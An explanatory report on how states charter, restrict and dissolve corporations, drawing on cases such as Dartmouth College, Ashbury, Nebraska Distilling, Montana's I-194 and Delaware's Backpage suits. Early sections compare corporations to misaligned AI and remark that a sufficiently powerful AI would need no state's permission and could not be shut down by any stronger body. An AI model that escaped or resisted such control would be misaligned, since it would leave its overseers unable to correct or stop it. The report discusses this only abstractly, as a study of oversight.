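# State power to charter, regulate and dissolve corporations as a check on misaligned organizations

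## Why a corporation depends on the state

A corporation is an organization that the law treats as a person, separate from the people who own it, run it or work for it. It can own a factory, sign a lease, sue a supplier and go bankrupt in its own name. It gets that standing from a state through a charter, which today is usually a short certificate that the founders file with a government office. The state that gives a charter can set conditions on it, penalize the people who misuse it and, as a last resort, dissolve the corporation.

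A state's powers over a company matter most when the company is misaligned, meaning that it persistently pursues ends that its members, its overseers or the public would reject. The term comes from AI safety research, where it describes AI systems with goals their makers did not want, and writers in that field often compare such systems to corporations. Humans seem to have one advantage with corporations, which is that a company needs a state's permission to exist, while a sufficiently powerful AI would not. How much this protects people depends on the terms of that permission and how easily a state can withdraw it.

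### What incorporation gives

George III's 1769 charter for Dartmouth College, reprinted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), lists most of what a corporation gets from the state. It made twelve trustees "one body corporate and politic". Under the college's name they could buy and hold land, accept gifts, sue and be sued, and pass all of this to their successors forever. The charter also set the college's purpose, which was to educate Native American youth, English youth "and any others", and capped the yearly income from its property at £6,000.

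A modern business corporation is a legal person separate from its owners. It can own property, sue, and exist indefinitely. Its owners have limited liability, which means they lose only what they invested if the company cannot pay its debts.

*The Essential Role of Organizational Law* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 2000) asks what people could no longer do if corporate, partnership and trust law disappeared and they had only contract, property and agency law to work with. They could still set voting rules, the division of profits and managers' duty of loyalty by contract, but they could not establish a ranking of creditors.

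A sole owner may want her suppliers to have first claim on her business's assets, ahead of the bank that financed her house. By default, all her creditors have an equal claim on everything she owns. To change that by contract, she would need the consent of every personal creditor, including future ones. Her suppliers could not check that she had obtained it, and she would be most tempted to skip it when money was short. If she skipped it, the suppliers could sue her but not the bank, which had promised them nothing. The arrangement would be unworkable for a business with a hundred co-owners, each with private debts.

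Incorporation puts everything the company owns into a separate pool of assets in one step. The company's creditors have first claim on that pool, and the law imposes this ranking on the owners' personal creditors whether or not they agreed to it. Hansmann and Kraakman call this affirmative asset partitioning and regard it as the one essential contribution of organizational law. *Organizational Law As Commitment Device* (Ricks 2016) describes asset partitioning as the dominant theory among business law scholars.

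Perpetual life is also hard to create by private contract. Any ordinary co-owner of property can force its division or sale, and courts enforce a promise not to do so only for a limited time. A shareholder has no such right, and if she goes bankrupt, her creditors get her shares, not the company's property.

Limited liability depends only partly on the state. Companies can limit their owners' liability to lenders and suppliers by contract, as they once did in England. By 1844 the country had nearly a thousand joint stock companies, some with thousands of shareholders. These companies were legally close to partnerships, and their shareholders were personally liable for the firm's debts. The companies wrote liability limits into their contracts, and a court upheld such a clause in 1852. But a pedestrian hit by a company's truck has no contract with the company, so only the state can prevent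 her from claiming the owners' houses and savings. Hansmann and Kraakman doubt that it should, because limited liability lets owners shift the cost of accidents onto people who had no say in the matter.

A state that withdraws a charter takes away something the owners could not recreate among themselves, but the business may survive. Partnership law also gives a firm's creditors first claim on the firm's assets, though it does not shield the partners from personal liability. A group that lost its charter could therefore in principle continue trading as a partnership at its members' own risk. That liability is a serious threat to rich owners with a dangerous product, but much less of one to owners who have nothing to lose.

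### From royal charter to filed form

Each early corporate charter was a separate political decision. The Crown granted Dartmouth's, and after independence state legislatures passed a special act for each new corporation. There were few business corporations in 1819, according to Chan Robles' *Corporate Charters*, a commentary on the US Constitution. When a legislature considered a petition for a bridge or a bank, it could ask what the public would get in return.

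General incorporation replaced that bargain with a procedure. New York opened incorporation to certain manufacturers under a general statute in 1811. England offered it to manufacturing firms in 1844 and added limited liability in 1855. California's 1849 constitution, as the law firm Allen Matkins notes, provided for incorporation under general laws. The charter is still a grant from the state, but an official now issues it to any applicant who meets the legal requirements, without having to decide whether the company is a good idea. Founders can usually leave the company's purpose open, and they can incorporate in the state whose law they prefer.

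### Three theories of what the state has made

Lawyers have long disagreed about what a charter creates, and Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, sorts their answers into three families.

Under the concession theory, the legislature creates the corporation, which has no existence apart from the law. On this view, the state needs no special authority to dissolve a corporation, because it is withdrawing its own grant. The only question is whether it has good reason to do so.

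The contract theory, also known as the aggregate theory, treats the corporation as a set of agreements among its members. The judge and scholar Richard Posner, whom Hansmann and Kraakman quote, thought that corporate law, apart from questions of injury to outsiders, mainly saves businesses from drafting the same terms repeatedly. If so, a state that dissolves a company is breaking up a private bargain and owes the parties a justification. But Hansmann and Kraakman point out that no agreement among members can bind the members' personal creditors or a pedestrian the company injures, so even under the contract theory, protection from these outsiders' claims has to come from the state.

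Realists hold that an organization acquires its own interests and identity, which the law recognizes rather than invents. On this view, dissolving a corporation starts to resemble penalizing a person and would call for the same legal process. Realism also implies that if a group existed before the state chartered it, revoking the charter may not end it.

None of the three theories of corporate personality rules out this power of the state. Chesterman writes that recognition as a legal person "remains in the gift of the state", whatever the philosophy behind it. He also cites John Dewey, who observed in 1926 that courts and legislators do their work without agreeing on any theory of personality. The theories mostly affect how much a state has to explain before it acts.

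### Dartmouth College and the reserved powers

For a time, American constitutional law limited the states' power over corporations. In 1815 a quarrel between Dartmouth's president and its trustees became an issue in New Hampshire politics. The legislature rewrote the royal charter, turned the college into a university, added nine trustees and set a board of twenty-five overseers above them. The old trustees refused to accept the change and sued William Woodward for the college's records, seal and account books. They lost in the state court but won in the US Supreme Court in 1819.

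Chief Justice John Marshall's opinion in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* contains the most famous statement of the concession theory. Marshall called the corporation "an artificial being, invisible, intangible", with no existence outside the law. Scholars have relied so heavily on that sentence and the next that *What Was the Dartmouth College Case Really About* (2021) calls the meaning they found there "talismanic". But New Hampshire lost the case. Marshall held that the charter recorded a contract between the college's donors and the Crown, that the state had inherited the Crown's side of it, and that the Constitution forbids states to impair the obligation of contracts. Later decisions applied the rule to ordinary businesses and then, without discussion, to companies formed under general statutes. Chan Robles remarks that without this rule, a charter issued over the counter would look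 like a liquor seller's license, which the state may end at will.

If a legislature wants authority to change a charter, Justice Joseph Story wrote in his concurring opinion, "it must be reserved in the grant" (as quoted in Open Textbooks for Hong Kong). States everywhere began reserving this authority, first in individual charters, then in general laws and constitutions. Constitutional reservations are the strongest because a later legislature cannot waive them for a favored company. A typical one, in the South Dakota Legislature's *Legislature's power to alter, revise, or annul corporate charters*, lets lawmakers annul a charter whenever they think it "injurious to the citizens of this state", provided they do no injustice to the incorporators. Oklahoma's clause, in Justia's *Section IX-47*, is nearly identical. Under both clauses, the legislature can act on its own opinion, without a crime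 or a court's finding.

States have also used the reserved power for much smaller changes. Michigan relied on it for an 1885 statute that let shareholders concentrate their votes on a few candidates for director. According to a later U.S. Supreme Court opinion, one company refused to count votes that way, and Michigan's high court upheld the statute and declared the candidates who had lost under the company's count elected.

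Even when a state has not reserved the power to change a corporation's charter, the corporation must obey ordinary law. Chan Robles lists cases in which Vermont could make chartered railways fence their tracks and Massachusetts could enforce prohibition against a company it had chartered to brew beer.

Some judges have suggested that legislatures must use the reserved power reasonably and in good faith, though Chan Robles finds no sign that the Supreme Court has ever struck down a law on that ground. The more important limit is that repeal ends the privileges that came with the charter but does not give the company's assets to the state. Creditors take what the company owes them, and the shareholders get the rest, which they can use to start another company.

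### The argument from state power

Where the state has reserved powers over corporations, the law supports a comforting argument that the state is stronger than a misaligned corporation and can dissolve it, whereas no stronger body could end a misaligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything).

Writers on AI have made similar arguments, though they usually stress restraint more than termination. The best known is the Cambridge political theorist David Runciman, in *The Handover* (2023). According to Smith's review of the book, *Cyborgs Old & New*, Runciman regards states and corporations as artificial intelligences that people built centuries ago, and as the best means of restraining the new kind. Slashdot's *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines* reproduces part of another review, which says the state has devolved some of its powers on corporations and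 given them limited autonomy to pursue particular purposes. The state can presumably withdraw that autonomy, but Runciman does not treat its control over corporations as guaranteed. In his account, corporations fail when their independence lets "those making the money" write their own rules, and states fail when they become exploitative and corrupt. He thinks citizens are safe only in a narrow corridor between these two failures.

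Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, attributes the limits on a corporation to the governments, rivals, trading partners and public that surround it, and to the legal sanctions its chief executive can personally face, whatever the company earns. The entry does not mention dissolution.

That entry belongs to a wider debate over whether corporations tell us anything about superintelligence. AISafety.info uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between superintelligence by speed, by quality and by collective effort, and concludes that corporations come close only to the collective kind. They can design every part of a smartphone, but no number of employees can write an operating system in a minute. Arbital adds that a company is often a worse strategist than its smartest employee, and that even a tobacco company consists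 of humans who would balk at their own destruction. These are good reasons to fear corporations less, but they have nothing to do with charters. Some of the safety credited to the state may therefore come from companies being slow and made up of people, and a company run by AI could be neither while still holding a charter.

A legal right to dissolve a company is therefore not enough to show that the state controls it. The following sections apply this report's own test, which none of these writers proposed. A power constrains an organization only if the state notices the conduct, acts in time, reaches the people and assets involved, and prevents the activity from resuming under another name.

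Any one of these can fail while the others hold. An office that charters every qualified applicant learns little about what the companies do next, and a repeal that takes a legislature a year will not stop a scheme that takes a month. Reach is difficult because a firm can partition its own assets. Hansmann and Kraakman describe a group that puts its hotels in one subsidiary and its oil business in another. If the hotel company gets into trouble, the parent may be tempted to strip its assets. A state that then dissolved the hotel company would be closing a company with little left in it, and the owners could charter a replacement by filing another form.

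## Limits on a company's purposes and powers

A state can try to control a company by writing its permitted business into the charter and denying legal effect to acts outside it. Lawyers call such acts ultra vires, Latin for "beyond the powers". Nineteenth-century courts enforced the rule strictly. It now rarely affects ordinary businesses, although Montana's voters adopted a new version in November 2026.

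A company's founders state its purposes, which in Britain traditionally went into an "objects clause". If someone sues over something the managers did and a court finds that the stated purposes do not cover it, the court either treats the act as void or orders the company to stop. The old rule applied whether or not the act was harmful, so even an honest and profitable contract was void if it fell outside the company's purposes.

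### The carriage maker's railway

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided the leading case, *Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company v. Riche*, in 1875. Ashbury's objects were to make and sell railway carriages and other rail equipment, to work as "mechanical engineers and general contractors", and to trade in materials such as timber and coal. Its directors bought a concession to build a railway in Belgium and hired Riche to construct the line. The company paid him part of the price, then ran into difficulties and backed out, and Riche sued for breach of contract.

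Riche lost because building a railway is a different business from making carriages for one, and the judges did not accept that the words "general contractors" covered it. Read broadly, those words would have allowed contracts of every kind and made the rest of the clause pointless, so the judges confined them to contracts connected with mechanical engineering. Riche also argued that the shareholders had approved the deal. Lord Cairns replied that even unanimous approval would not have made the contract valid, because the company had never had the legal capacity to make it and the shareholders could not grant that capacity.

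The judges wanted to protect shareholders, who had invested in a carriage maker, and creditors, who relied on its funds. But the contractor bore the loss, while the company escaped a contract its directors had made. Courts justified this by assuming that outsiders had read the objects clause, since it was on public file. In *Re Jon Beauforte* (1953), a company registered to make clothes had switched to making veneered panels and failed. A merchant who had supplied coke to heat its factory could not claim payment in the winding up, because he was presumed to know its objects clause and had seen letterhead describing the new business.

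### How the limit lost its force

Companies soon learned to avoid the rule by writing broad objects clauses. In *Cotman v. Brougham* (1918), a rubber company had underwritten shares in an oil company. Its objects clause had some thirty paragraphs, the last of which made each a separate object, not limited by the others. The House of Lords upheld the transaction, though Lord Wrenbury complained that such clauses buried a company's real business under a mass of words. In 1966 the Court of Appeal accepted an even looser clause, which let a housebuilder take up any trade its directors thought would go well with its main business.

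American founders no longer need to write a long list of purposes. Under Delaware's General Corporation Law, they can state that the company's purpose is to engage in "any lawful act or activity" for which corporations may be organized.

Legislatures also began protecting outsiders when a company exceeded its powers. Under section 31 of Britain's Companies Act 2006, a company's objects are unrestricted unless its articles, the company's internal rules, specifically restrict them. Under section 39, nobody can challenge the validity of a company's act by arguing that the company lacked capacity under its constitution. Someone in Riche's position today could therefore enforce his contract even if the company's articles limited it to carriages. Charitable companies are a partial exception.

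Section 124 of Delaware's statute also keeps unauthorized acts valid, but it allows three kinds of lawsuit over them. First, a stockholder can sue the company to stop an unauthorized act. If the act is part of a contract, the court can cancel the contract only if that is fair to everyone involved, and it can award the other party its losses but not the profits it expected. Second, the company, or stockholders suing on its behalf, can recover losses from the directors and officers responsible. Third, the attorney general can sue to stop unauthorized business or to dissolve the company.

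British law gives shareholders a similar right to block an act beyond the directors' powers, unless the company has already committed itself. The company can also sue directors who ignore its constitution. A neighbour or customer harmed by a company cannot use the doctrine against it in either system. And if a charter allows any lawful business, even those who can sue have grounds only if the company breaks the law.

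### Unlawful business

That exception matters because no charter authorizes crime. Kent Greenfield, a law professor at Boston College, built on it in *Ultra Vires Lives!* (2001), arguing that if a company may pursue only lawful business, breaking the law is ultra vires, and shareholders or the attorney general can ask a court to stop it.

He was arguing against the view, associated with the law and economics scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, that managers may break some regulations when the profit exceeds the expected fine. Suppose a factory dumps waste because the penalty is lower than the cost of disposal. A shareholder who sues the directors for damages has to show that the company lost money, but the dumping was profitable. An ultra vires claim avoids that problem because the shareholder asks only for an order to stop the dumping.

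The Massey Energy litigation gave the idea some support. In April 2010 an explosion at Massey's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Stockholders accused the directors of knowingly letting the company flout safety rules, and asked Delaware's Court of Chancery to delay Massey's sale to a rival, Alpha Natural Resources. Judge Leo Strine wrote in 2011 that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers", and that directors may not seek profit by illegal means. He thought the claims against the directors were strong enough to survive a motion to dismiss. But he refused to delay the sale, and the right to sue the directors on Massey's behalf passed to Alpha.

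Strine applied the directors' duty of loyalty to the company, not section 124, so the case shows that the lawful-purpose limit still matters but not that ultra vires suits work. It also suggests a reply to Greenfield. Mine safety law already prohibited what Massey did, and regulators could already inspect its mines, fine it and shut down dangerous areas. Calling the same violations ultra vires would have added another possible plaintiff and another route to an injunction. That plaintiff would often be a shareholder who was profiting from the violations and knew less about them than a mine inspector. Greenfield's version could still help where a regulator is weak or unwilling to act, but it cannot be used against harmful conduct that no law yet forbids.

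### The Montana Plan

The campaign for the Montana Plan takes the opposite approach. It tries to put election spending, which is now lawful for corporations, beyond their powers (ultra vires).

In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on independent election spending by corporations and unions. Justia's *Citizens United v. FEC* summarizes Justice Anthony Kennedy's reasoning: government may not even out speakers' access to the public, and the corruption that justifies spending limits is the exchange of money for favours. Two years later the Court applied the ruling to strike down Montana's own ban, which voters had passed in 1912 out of anger at the copper companies.

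Tom Moore, a former federal election official now at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, proposed a way around these rulings. He argues that a state creates corporations from nothing and that no court has ever required it to give them the power to spend on politics. He told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Montana voters take on Citizens United with a ballot initiative*, that this approach redefines corporations rather than regulating them. The argument combines the concession theory with the states' reserved power to amend charters.

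Parts of the measure's full text, in the Montana Secretary of State's *Ballot Language for Initiative No. 194 (I-194)*, resemble the rule in *Ashbury*. "Artificial persons", which include nonprofits, partnerships and trusts as well as corporations, have the powers necessary or convenient for their lawful purposes, and political spending can never count as one of those powers. Any such spending is void from the beginning, nobody can ratify it afterwards, and it creates no enforceable rights. Like Riche, a television station that sold a company a campaign advertisement could apparently be unable to collect payment.

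The company also forfeits its charter privileges, including limited liability and perpetual existence. To get them back, it must give up an amount equal to what it spent, certify that it will comply in future and meet any other conditions the state sets. Individuals, political committees and genuine news coverage are exempt. Moore concedes that Elon Musk could still write a large cheque to a Montana campaign, but he expects the measure to stop donors from hiding behind nonprofits that do not disclose who funds them.

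An out-of-state company that pays for political activity in Montana automatically counts as doing business there. But Montana can take away only privileges that Montana law grants. A Delaware corporation could lose its standing to do business in Montana while keeping its Delaware charter and the limited liability that comes with it.

#### From drafting to the ballot

The campaign's first draft was a constitutional amendment that revoked every power of every artificial person and then granted back all of them except the power to spend money on politics. An article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2025) predicted that this design would avoid ambiguity and encourage judges to review the amendment narrowly. Instead, the design caused the draft to fail. In January 2026 the Montana Supreme Court held in *Transparent Election Initiative v. Knudsen* (2026) that the draft combined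 at least two constitutional changes that voters were entitled to consider separately. A voter might want companies out of elections without wanting to disturb all their other powers. The court did not rule on free speech.

The campaign returned with narrower measures, a new amendment and an ordinary statute, I-194. Business groups tried to stop the plan before the vote, but the Montana Supreme Court unanimously dismissed their challenge because it is reluctant to rule on an initiative's constitutionality in advance, as Drew (2026) reported in *Montana Supreme Court dismisses constitutionality challenge to ‘The Montana Plan’ initiative*.

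The central legal question then came up in a dispute over the amendment's ballot description. Attorney General Austin Knudsen had written that the measure "prohibits" political spending, while the campaign insisted that it only declined to grant a power. In its June ruling, the Montana Supreme Court (*Transparent Election Initiative v. Knudsen*, 2026 MT 126) compared this to arguing over whether a glass is half full or half empty, and found neither description misleading. But the court struck another of Knudsen's sentences because voters could take it to mean that the amendment expressly revoked constitutional rights.

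I-194 passed on 3 November by 65% to 34%, with 97% of the vote counted. Opponents sued in federal court 18 minutes before the Associated Press called the result, according to the Free Speech Center's *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge* (2026). The state Republican Party is not a corporation, but it joined several nonprofits in the suit because it benefits from corporations' independent spending, according to Winger's *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative* (2026).

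Knudsen would have to enforce the new law, which he regards as an infringement of free speech. O'Neil (2026) reported in *Knudsen won’t defend I-194’s constitutionality* that he would not defend it in court. By 20 November the campaign had asked to defend it in his place (O’Brien, 2026, *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court intervenes.

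#### Powers or rights

The main objection is that a state cannot turn a constitutional right into a corporate power just by calling it one. Bradley Smith, a former chairman of the Federal Election Commission, told Osmonbekov that states can regulate corporations but cannot make them give up constitutional protections in exchange for the benefits of incorporation. *Hawaii's end run around ‘Citizens United’ faces a First Amendment roadblock* (Reason magazine, 2026) makes a similar point about a related law in Hawaii.

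Precedent favours the objectors. The majority in *Citizens United* wrote that a state may not demand "the forfeiture of First Amendment rights" in exchange for corporate advantages. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Court struck down a Massachusetts ban on corporate spending in many ballot campaigns. Justice William Rehnquist quoted Marshall's description of the corporation as an artificial being, but in dissent. Moore's theory would also give states more power than its supporters want. If a state can withhold the power to pay for a campaign advertisement, it could presumably withhold the power to publish a newspaper, and I-194 spares the press only because its drafters chose to exempt it.

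Moore can fairly answer that these cases concerned bans on spending, and that no court has decided whether a state must grant companies the power to spend. Greenwood, a commentator quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Dark Money Critics Wield Corporate Law Against Citizens United*, thought even the present Supreme Court would hesitate to turn corporate law into a First Amendment matter. Still, a law looks very much like a ban if it removes a power companies already have because voters dislike how companies use it.

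Hawaii may get an answer first. Its legislature passed Act 11, the first law of this kind, and the governor signed it on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. *Act 11 lawsuit tracker* (Wing, 2026), a page from an advocacy group that supports the law, follows two federal suits against it. A local think tank filed one in June, and the US Chamber of Commerce announced the other in September in *U.S. Chamber Challenges Hawaii Law Restricting First Amendment Rights* (2026). The same judge has both cases, and as of 13 November she had not ruled on either request to suspend the law. Opposition extends beyond business, and *Lines Drawn On Citizens United Might Surprise You* (Honolulu Civil Beat, 2026) reports criticism from both liberals and conservatives.

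Moore has also testified for a similar bill, HF 3419, before the Minnesota House of Representatives. In Colorado, the proposed initiative *Limits on Political Spending by Artificial Persons* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) uses the old term, calling such spending "ultra vires and void".

### A purpose clause as a limit on goals

A narrow purpose clause is a good way to catch a company straying from the business it was chartered for. If a company chartered to run hospitals starts speculating in land, a shareholder can object without proving that the speculation is illegal or harmful. This is an advantage over ordinary regulation, which usually comes only after lawmakers have recognized a danger. But the clause works only if someone with the right to sue notices the change and wants to stop it.

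The clause offers much less protection when a company causes harm while doing what it was set up to do. Massey existed to mine coal, and a charter confined to coal mining would have allowed it to run the mine that exploded. Courts also let a company do whatever is reasonably incidental to its purposes, a rule the House of Lords laid down in *Attorney General v. Great Eastern Railway* (1880). Almost any purpose is easier to achieve with more money, more political influence and fewer competitors, so even a narrow clause leaves a company room to pursue all three.

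Founders could address a harm in the purpose clause, for example by chartering a company "to mine coal safely". A court would then have to decide what "safely" meant, probably after an accident, and safety regulations already define it in more detail. Delaware's public benefit corporations must name a public benefit in their charters, but this can also be open to interpretation. The AI developer Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. People who disagree completely about what the company should do next could all claim to be following that purpose. Only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance the public benefit against profit.

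Withholding a particular power, as Montana has tried to do, targets harmful methods more directly than limiting a company's purposes, because it applies whatever those purposes are. But legislators have to identify the method in advance, and a company can look for another that they did not list.

Owners can also change a company's purpose. In Delaware an amendment ordinarily needs the board's approval and a majority of the voting stock, and in Britain it needs three-quarters of the votes cast. A purpose clause can therefore protect shareholders from managers who depart from it, but it gives the public little protection when the shareholders support the departure. The purpose statement in Delaware's draft act for AI-run companies could have the same weakness, unless someone other than the owners has to approve changes to it.

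## Revoking a charter for misconduct

After a company has abused its charter, the state can ask a court to revoke it, a step that lawyers sometimes call the corporate death penalty. Unlike limits on a company's purposes and powers, revocation can address harms that no one foresaw. US courts have mostly revoked the charters of companies that were small, criminal or already out of business.

### From royal writ to statute

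The suit descends from quo warranto, Latin for "by what warrant". In medieval England, the Crown could demand that anyone who claimed a royal office or privilege prove his right to it, and anyone who failed lost the office or privilege. The original writ was slow, and the Crown was bound by any judgment against it, according to *Quo Warranto in Missouri* (1972), a law review note. Royal lawyers came to prefer a quicker version, which began as a criminal proceeding and gradually became a civil one. From 1710, a private person could ask the Crown's attorney to bring it, if a court agreed.

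American states adopted the procedure and applied it to companies, since a corporation's existence is also a privilege the state has granted. In *Dartmouth College*, Marshall had protected a charter from a legislature by treating it as a contract. Later judges reasoned that a company can break that contract. In *Darnell and Others v. State* (1886), the Arkansas Supreme Court found a tacit condition in every charter that the company may lose its charter for wilfully misusing or neglecting its powers in matters that "go to the essence of the contract".

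Minnesota's high court held in *State v. Minnesota Thresher Manufacturing Co.* (1889) that the suit exists to protect the public, and that people with private grievances should bring their own cases. The misuse must threaten substantial injury to the public or defeat the purpose of the charter, and ordinarily it must be something no other kind of lawsuit can remedy. A company that cheats its suppliers would therefore usually keep its charter, because the suppliers can sue. This limit has probably tightened, since regulators can now act against many public harms that had no other remedy in 1889.

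### How a revocation suit works

Delaware's constitution requires the legislature to provide for revoking corporate charters for "abuse, misuse, or nonuse" of corporate powers, and it makes the attorney general responsible for bringing the suit. Under Section 284 of the state's corporation law, the case goes to the Court of Chancery, where a judge decides it without a jury. A private person can ask the attorney general to sue but cannot sue independently.

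Other states divide the decision differently. In Maryland, a state department must first authorize the attorney general to act. In Missouri, the 1972 note explains, a government attorney has complete discretion to refuse a private party's request, but once he agrees, that party controls the case and must consent before he can drop it. Minnesota appears to leave the attorney general the least choice. Under section 556.07 (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *Corporate Charter, Vacation*, 2023), he "shall" sue in every case of public interest where he has reason to believe he can prove the misconduct, though he decides whether he can prove it. He must also sue in other cases if someone guarantees the state's costs.

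The grounds for revoking a charter are broad. In Minnesota, they include breaking the law under which the company was formed, abusing its powers and using powers the law never gave it. New York's section 1101, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Attorney-general's action for judicial dissolution*, covers a company that obtained its charter by fraud or ran its business in a "persistently fraudulent or illegal manner". Delaware bars suits over nonuse during a company's first two years but provides no such grace period for abuse, according to FindLaw's *Revocation or forfeiture of charter; proceedings*.

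Because the suit is civil, the state does not need a criminal conviction. H2O's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024), part of an open legal casebook, describes an Illinois medical college that sold degrees to anyone who paid $25. The college lost its charter in 1899 without any finding that it had committed a crime. Repeatedly breaking the law may not be enough to justify revocation. A Tennessee trial court revoked the charter of a Nashville baseball club that kept playing on Sundays, but the state's supreme court reversed the decision in 1912. It reasoned that if the games were too minor to prosecute as a misdemeanor, they could not justify ending the club. New York gives the parties a right to a jury, according to FindLaw's *Attorney-general's action for judicial dissolution*.

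A judge who finds misconduct can order something milder than revocation. Justia's *Maryland Corporations and Associations Section 3-513* lets the court dismiss the case or set a deadline by which the company must fix the problem to keep its charter. The court can revoke the charter immediately only if it finds both a legal cause and a public interest in revocation. Missouri judges can take away just the power that a company has abused. In 1937 they ordered a debt collection company to stop practising law illegally but let it go on collecting debts. They can also impose a fine and revoke the charter only if the company fails to pay.

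If the court revokes a charter, section 284 lets the Court of Chancery appoint a trustee or receiver to close the company down. The court can also make whatever orders are fair to the stockholders and creditors. As when a legislature repeals a charter, the stockholders keep any surplus and can start a new company.

### The whisky trust

In *State v. Nebraska Distilling Co* (1890), which is among the best-known charter revocations, the Nebraska Supreme Court acted too late to save the business. The company ran a profitable distillery in Nebraska City that employed 50 to 60 people and made about 2,700 gallons a day. In December 1887 its shareholders handed their stock to the Distillers' and Cattle Feeders' Trust, an Illinois combination that controlled most of the distilleries north and west of the Ohio River. To hold prices up, the trust kept only about fourteen of them running, and it closed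 the Nebraska plant around 1 July 1888.

Nebraska's attorney general brought quo warranto proceedings against the company. In January 1890 the trust had the plant sold to a former officer of the company, on condition that nobody use it for distilling. In February it sent agents to remove the stills and pumps. The court ruled in May that joining a monopoly was beyond the company's powers and annulled its charter.

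The company's directors had already voted to surrender its charter before the court ruled. By then the trust had no use for the company and only wanted to stop anyone from reviving the distillery. The more useful part of the ruling was an injunction that protected the property while the judges decided who should have it.

The trust itself became an Illinois corporation in February 1890, with $35 million in capital, and the attorney general of Illinois sued it in turn. In *Distilling & Cattle Feeding Co. v. People ex rel. Moloney* (1895), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a charter to run distilleries gave no power to acquire nearly all the distilleries in the country. The Chicago Daily Tribune's *Death of the Trust* reported that the company had two years to wind up. By then a receiver had already taken charge of it, and its plants soon passed to a new company, American Spirits Manufacturing.

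### Tobacco's research council and Unocal

A century later, in 1997, New York's attorney general asked a court to dissolve two organizations created by the cigarette companies, on grounds of fraud, according to a brief by the US Justice Department in its own case against the industry. The Council for Tobacco Research dated from 1954, when the companies promised smokers independent research in advertisements in 448 newspapers. The Tobacco Institute, founded in 1958, handled public relations.

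The court never had to rule on whether to dissolve the two organizations. The council dissolved itself in November 1998 and the institute in August 2000, after the cigarette companies had settled lawsuits with the states. The 1998 national settlement, published by the Idaho Attorney General (2018), required both to close, along with a third organization, the Center for Indoor Air Research. It also provided for oversight of any new tobacco trade association, which would cover a replacement set up by the same sponsors.

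The cigarette companies that sponsored the two organizations kept their own charters. The Justice Department argued that the companies were continuing the fraud even though the organizations had been dissolved. A federal judge agreed in 2006 that the companies had deceived the public for decades and were likely to do so again.

Activists tried to use the power against a large operating company in September 1998. The Daily Journal's *Groups Want AG to Dissolve Unocal Over Alleged Abuses* (1998) reported that a coalition of nearly 30 members, including the National Lawyers Guild and Rainforest Action Network, had asked California's attorney general, Dan Lungren, to revoke the charter of Unocal, an oil company. The coalition accused Unocal of decades of environmental destruction, among other wrongs. Lungren refused without giving a reason, so the activists tried again with his successor, Bill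 Lockyer.

Lockyer also refused, and explained why to protesters in Los Angeles in 2000. According to CorpWatch's *US: CA Attorney General Refuses to Revoke Unocal's Charter*, an activist account, he said his office could not investigate human rights abuses abroad and had no client in the matter. One protester replied that the people of California were his client. Lockyer later told law students that he did have the authority to seek revocation and might use it in a proper case.

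No judge heard the evidence against Unocal, because the attorney general controlled access to the court. A victory might not have achieved much anyway, since the petition concerned Union Oil Company of California, whose parent held a Delaware charter that a California court could not revoke.

### Backpage and Delaware's shell companies

Until July 2018, Delaware's attorney general could ask a court to dissolve a corporation for misconduct, but not an LLC, the more flexible form that many small businesses and shell companies use. The legislature then extended the power to LLCs. The attorney general first used it against Backpage, a classified advertising website that had become notorious for sex trafficking.

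Backpage had no physical presence in Delaware. It stayed in "good standing" there by paying $300 a year, the Associated Press (2018) reported. By the time the state sued in November 2018, federal agents had shut the site down and its companies had pleaded guilty. The following June, the Delaware Department of Justice's *Backpage.com to Lose Delaware LLC Formations* (2019) announced a consent judgment under which four LLCs would lose their certificates.

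Dissolving a company too early can interfere with efforts to punish it. Federal prosecutors in Arizona asked Delaware to keep the LLCs in existence until the criminal cases and related claims on their assets were over, so the judgment set the cancellation for 31 days after they ended.

In September 2019 Delaware sued to dissolve 15 more entities, listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *Attorney General seeks dissolution of 15 Delaware LLCs and corporations* (2019). Six belonged to Paul Manafort and Richard Gates, who had run Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and used the companies to hide income from Ukraine. Michael Cohen, Trump's former lawyer, had used another to pay an adult film actress. Others had links to drug trafficking, and one was under sanctions for undermining democracy in Zimbabwe.

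Most of these suits followed action by other authorities. Manafort, Gates and Cohen had already pleaded guilty, and the US government had sanctioned the Zimbabwe-linked company in February 2009, more than ten years before Delaware acted. Seven of the fifteen had also failed to pay their Delaware taxes or to keep the local agent the state requires.

### The Trump Organization

The most prominent recent attempt targeted an operating business. In September 2023 a New York judge, Arthur Engoron, found that Donald Trump and his companies had fraudulently inflated the value of their properties. He cancelled the companies' business certificates and ordered a receiver to manage their dissolution. The attorney general had sued under a general anti-fraud statute instead of section 1101, and the certificates that the anti-fraud statute lets a judge cancel are registrations of business names. Lawyers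 on both sides were unsure how the order would affect the companies themselves.

An appeals court suspended the cancellation in October 2023, and Engoron withdrew it in February 2024. According to H2O's summary of the decision, he saw little risk of future fraud because an independent monitor and a compliance director would be watching the business. He imposed a large financial penalty instead. In August 2025 an appeals court threw out that penalty, which had grown to about half a billion dollars with interest, but left the finding of fraud in place.

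Engoron's retreat followed the logic of the Minnesota rule. When a court has a less drastic way to protect the public, it has little reason to dissolve a company that has tenants, lenders and employees.

### How often states revoke charters

No state seems to publish a figure for charters revoked for misconduct, and there appears to be no systematic national count for any period. State statistics on "revoked" or "forfeited" companies are misleading here because most of those companies only missed a tax payment or a filing. The casebook on H2O calls revocation for misconduct rare, and the Daily Journal described California's version as seldom used.

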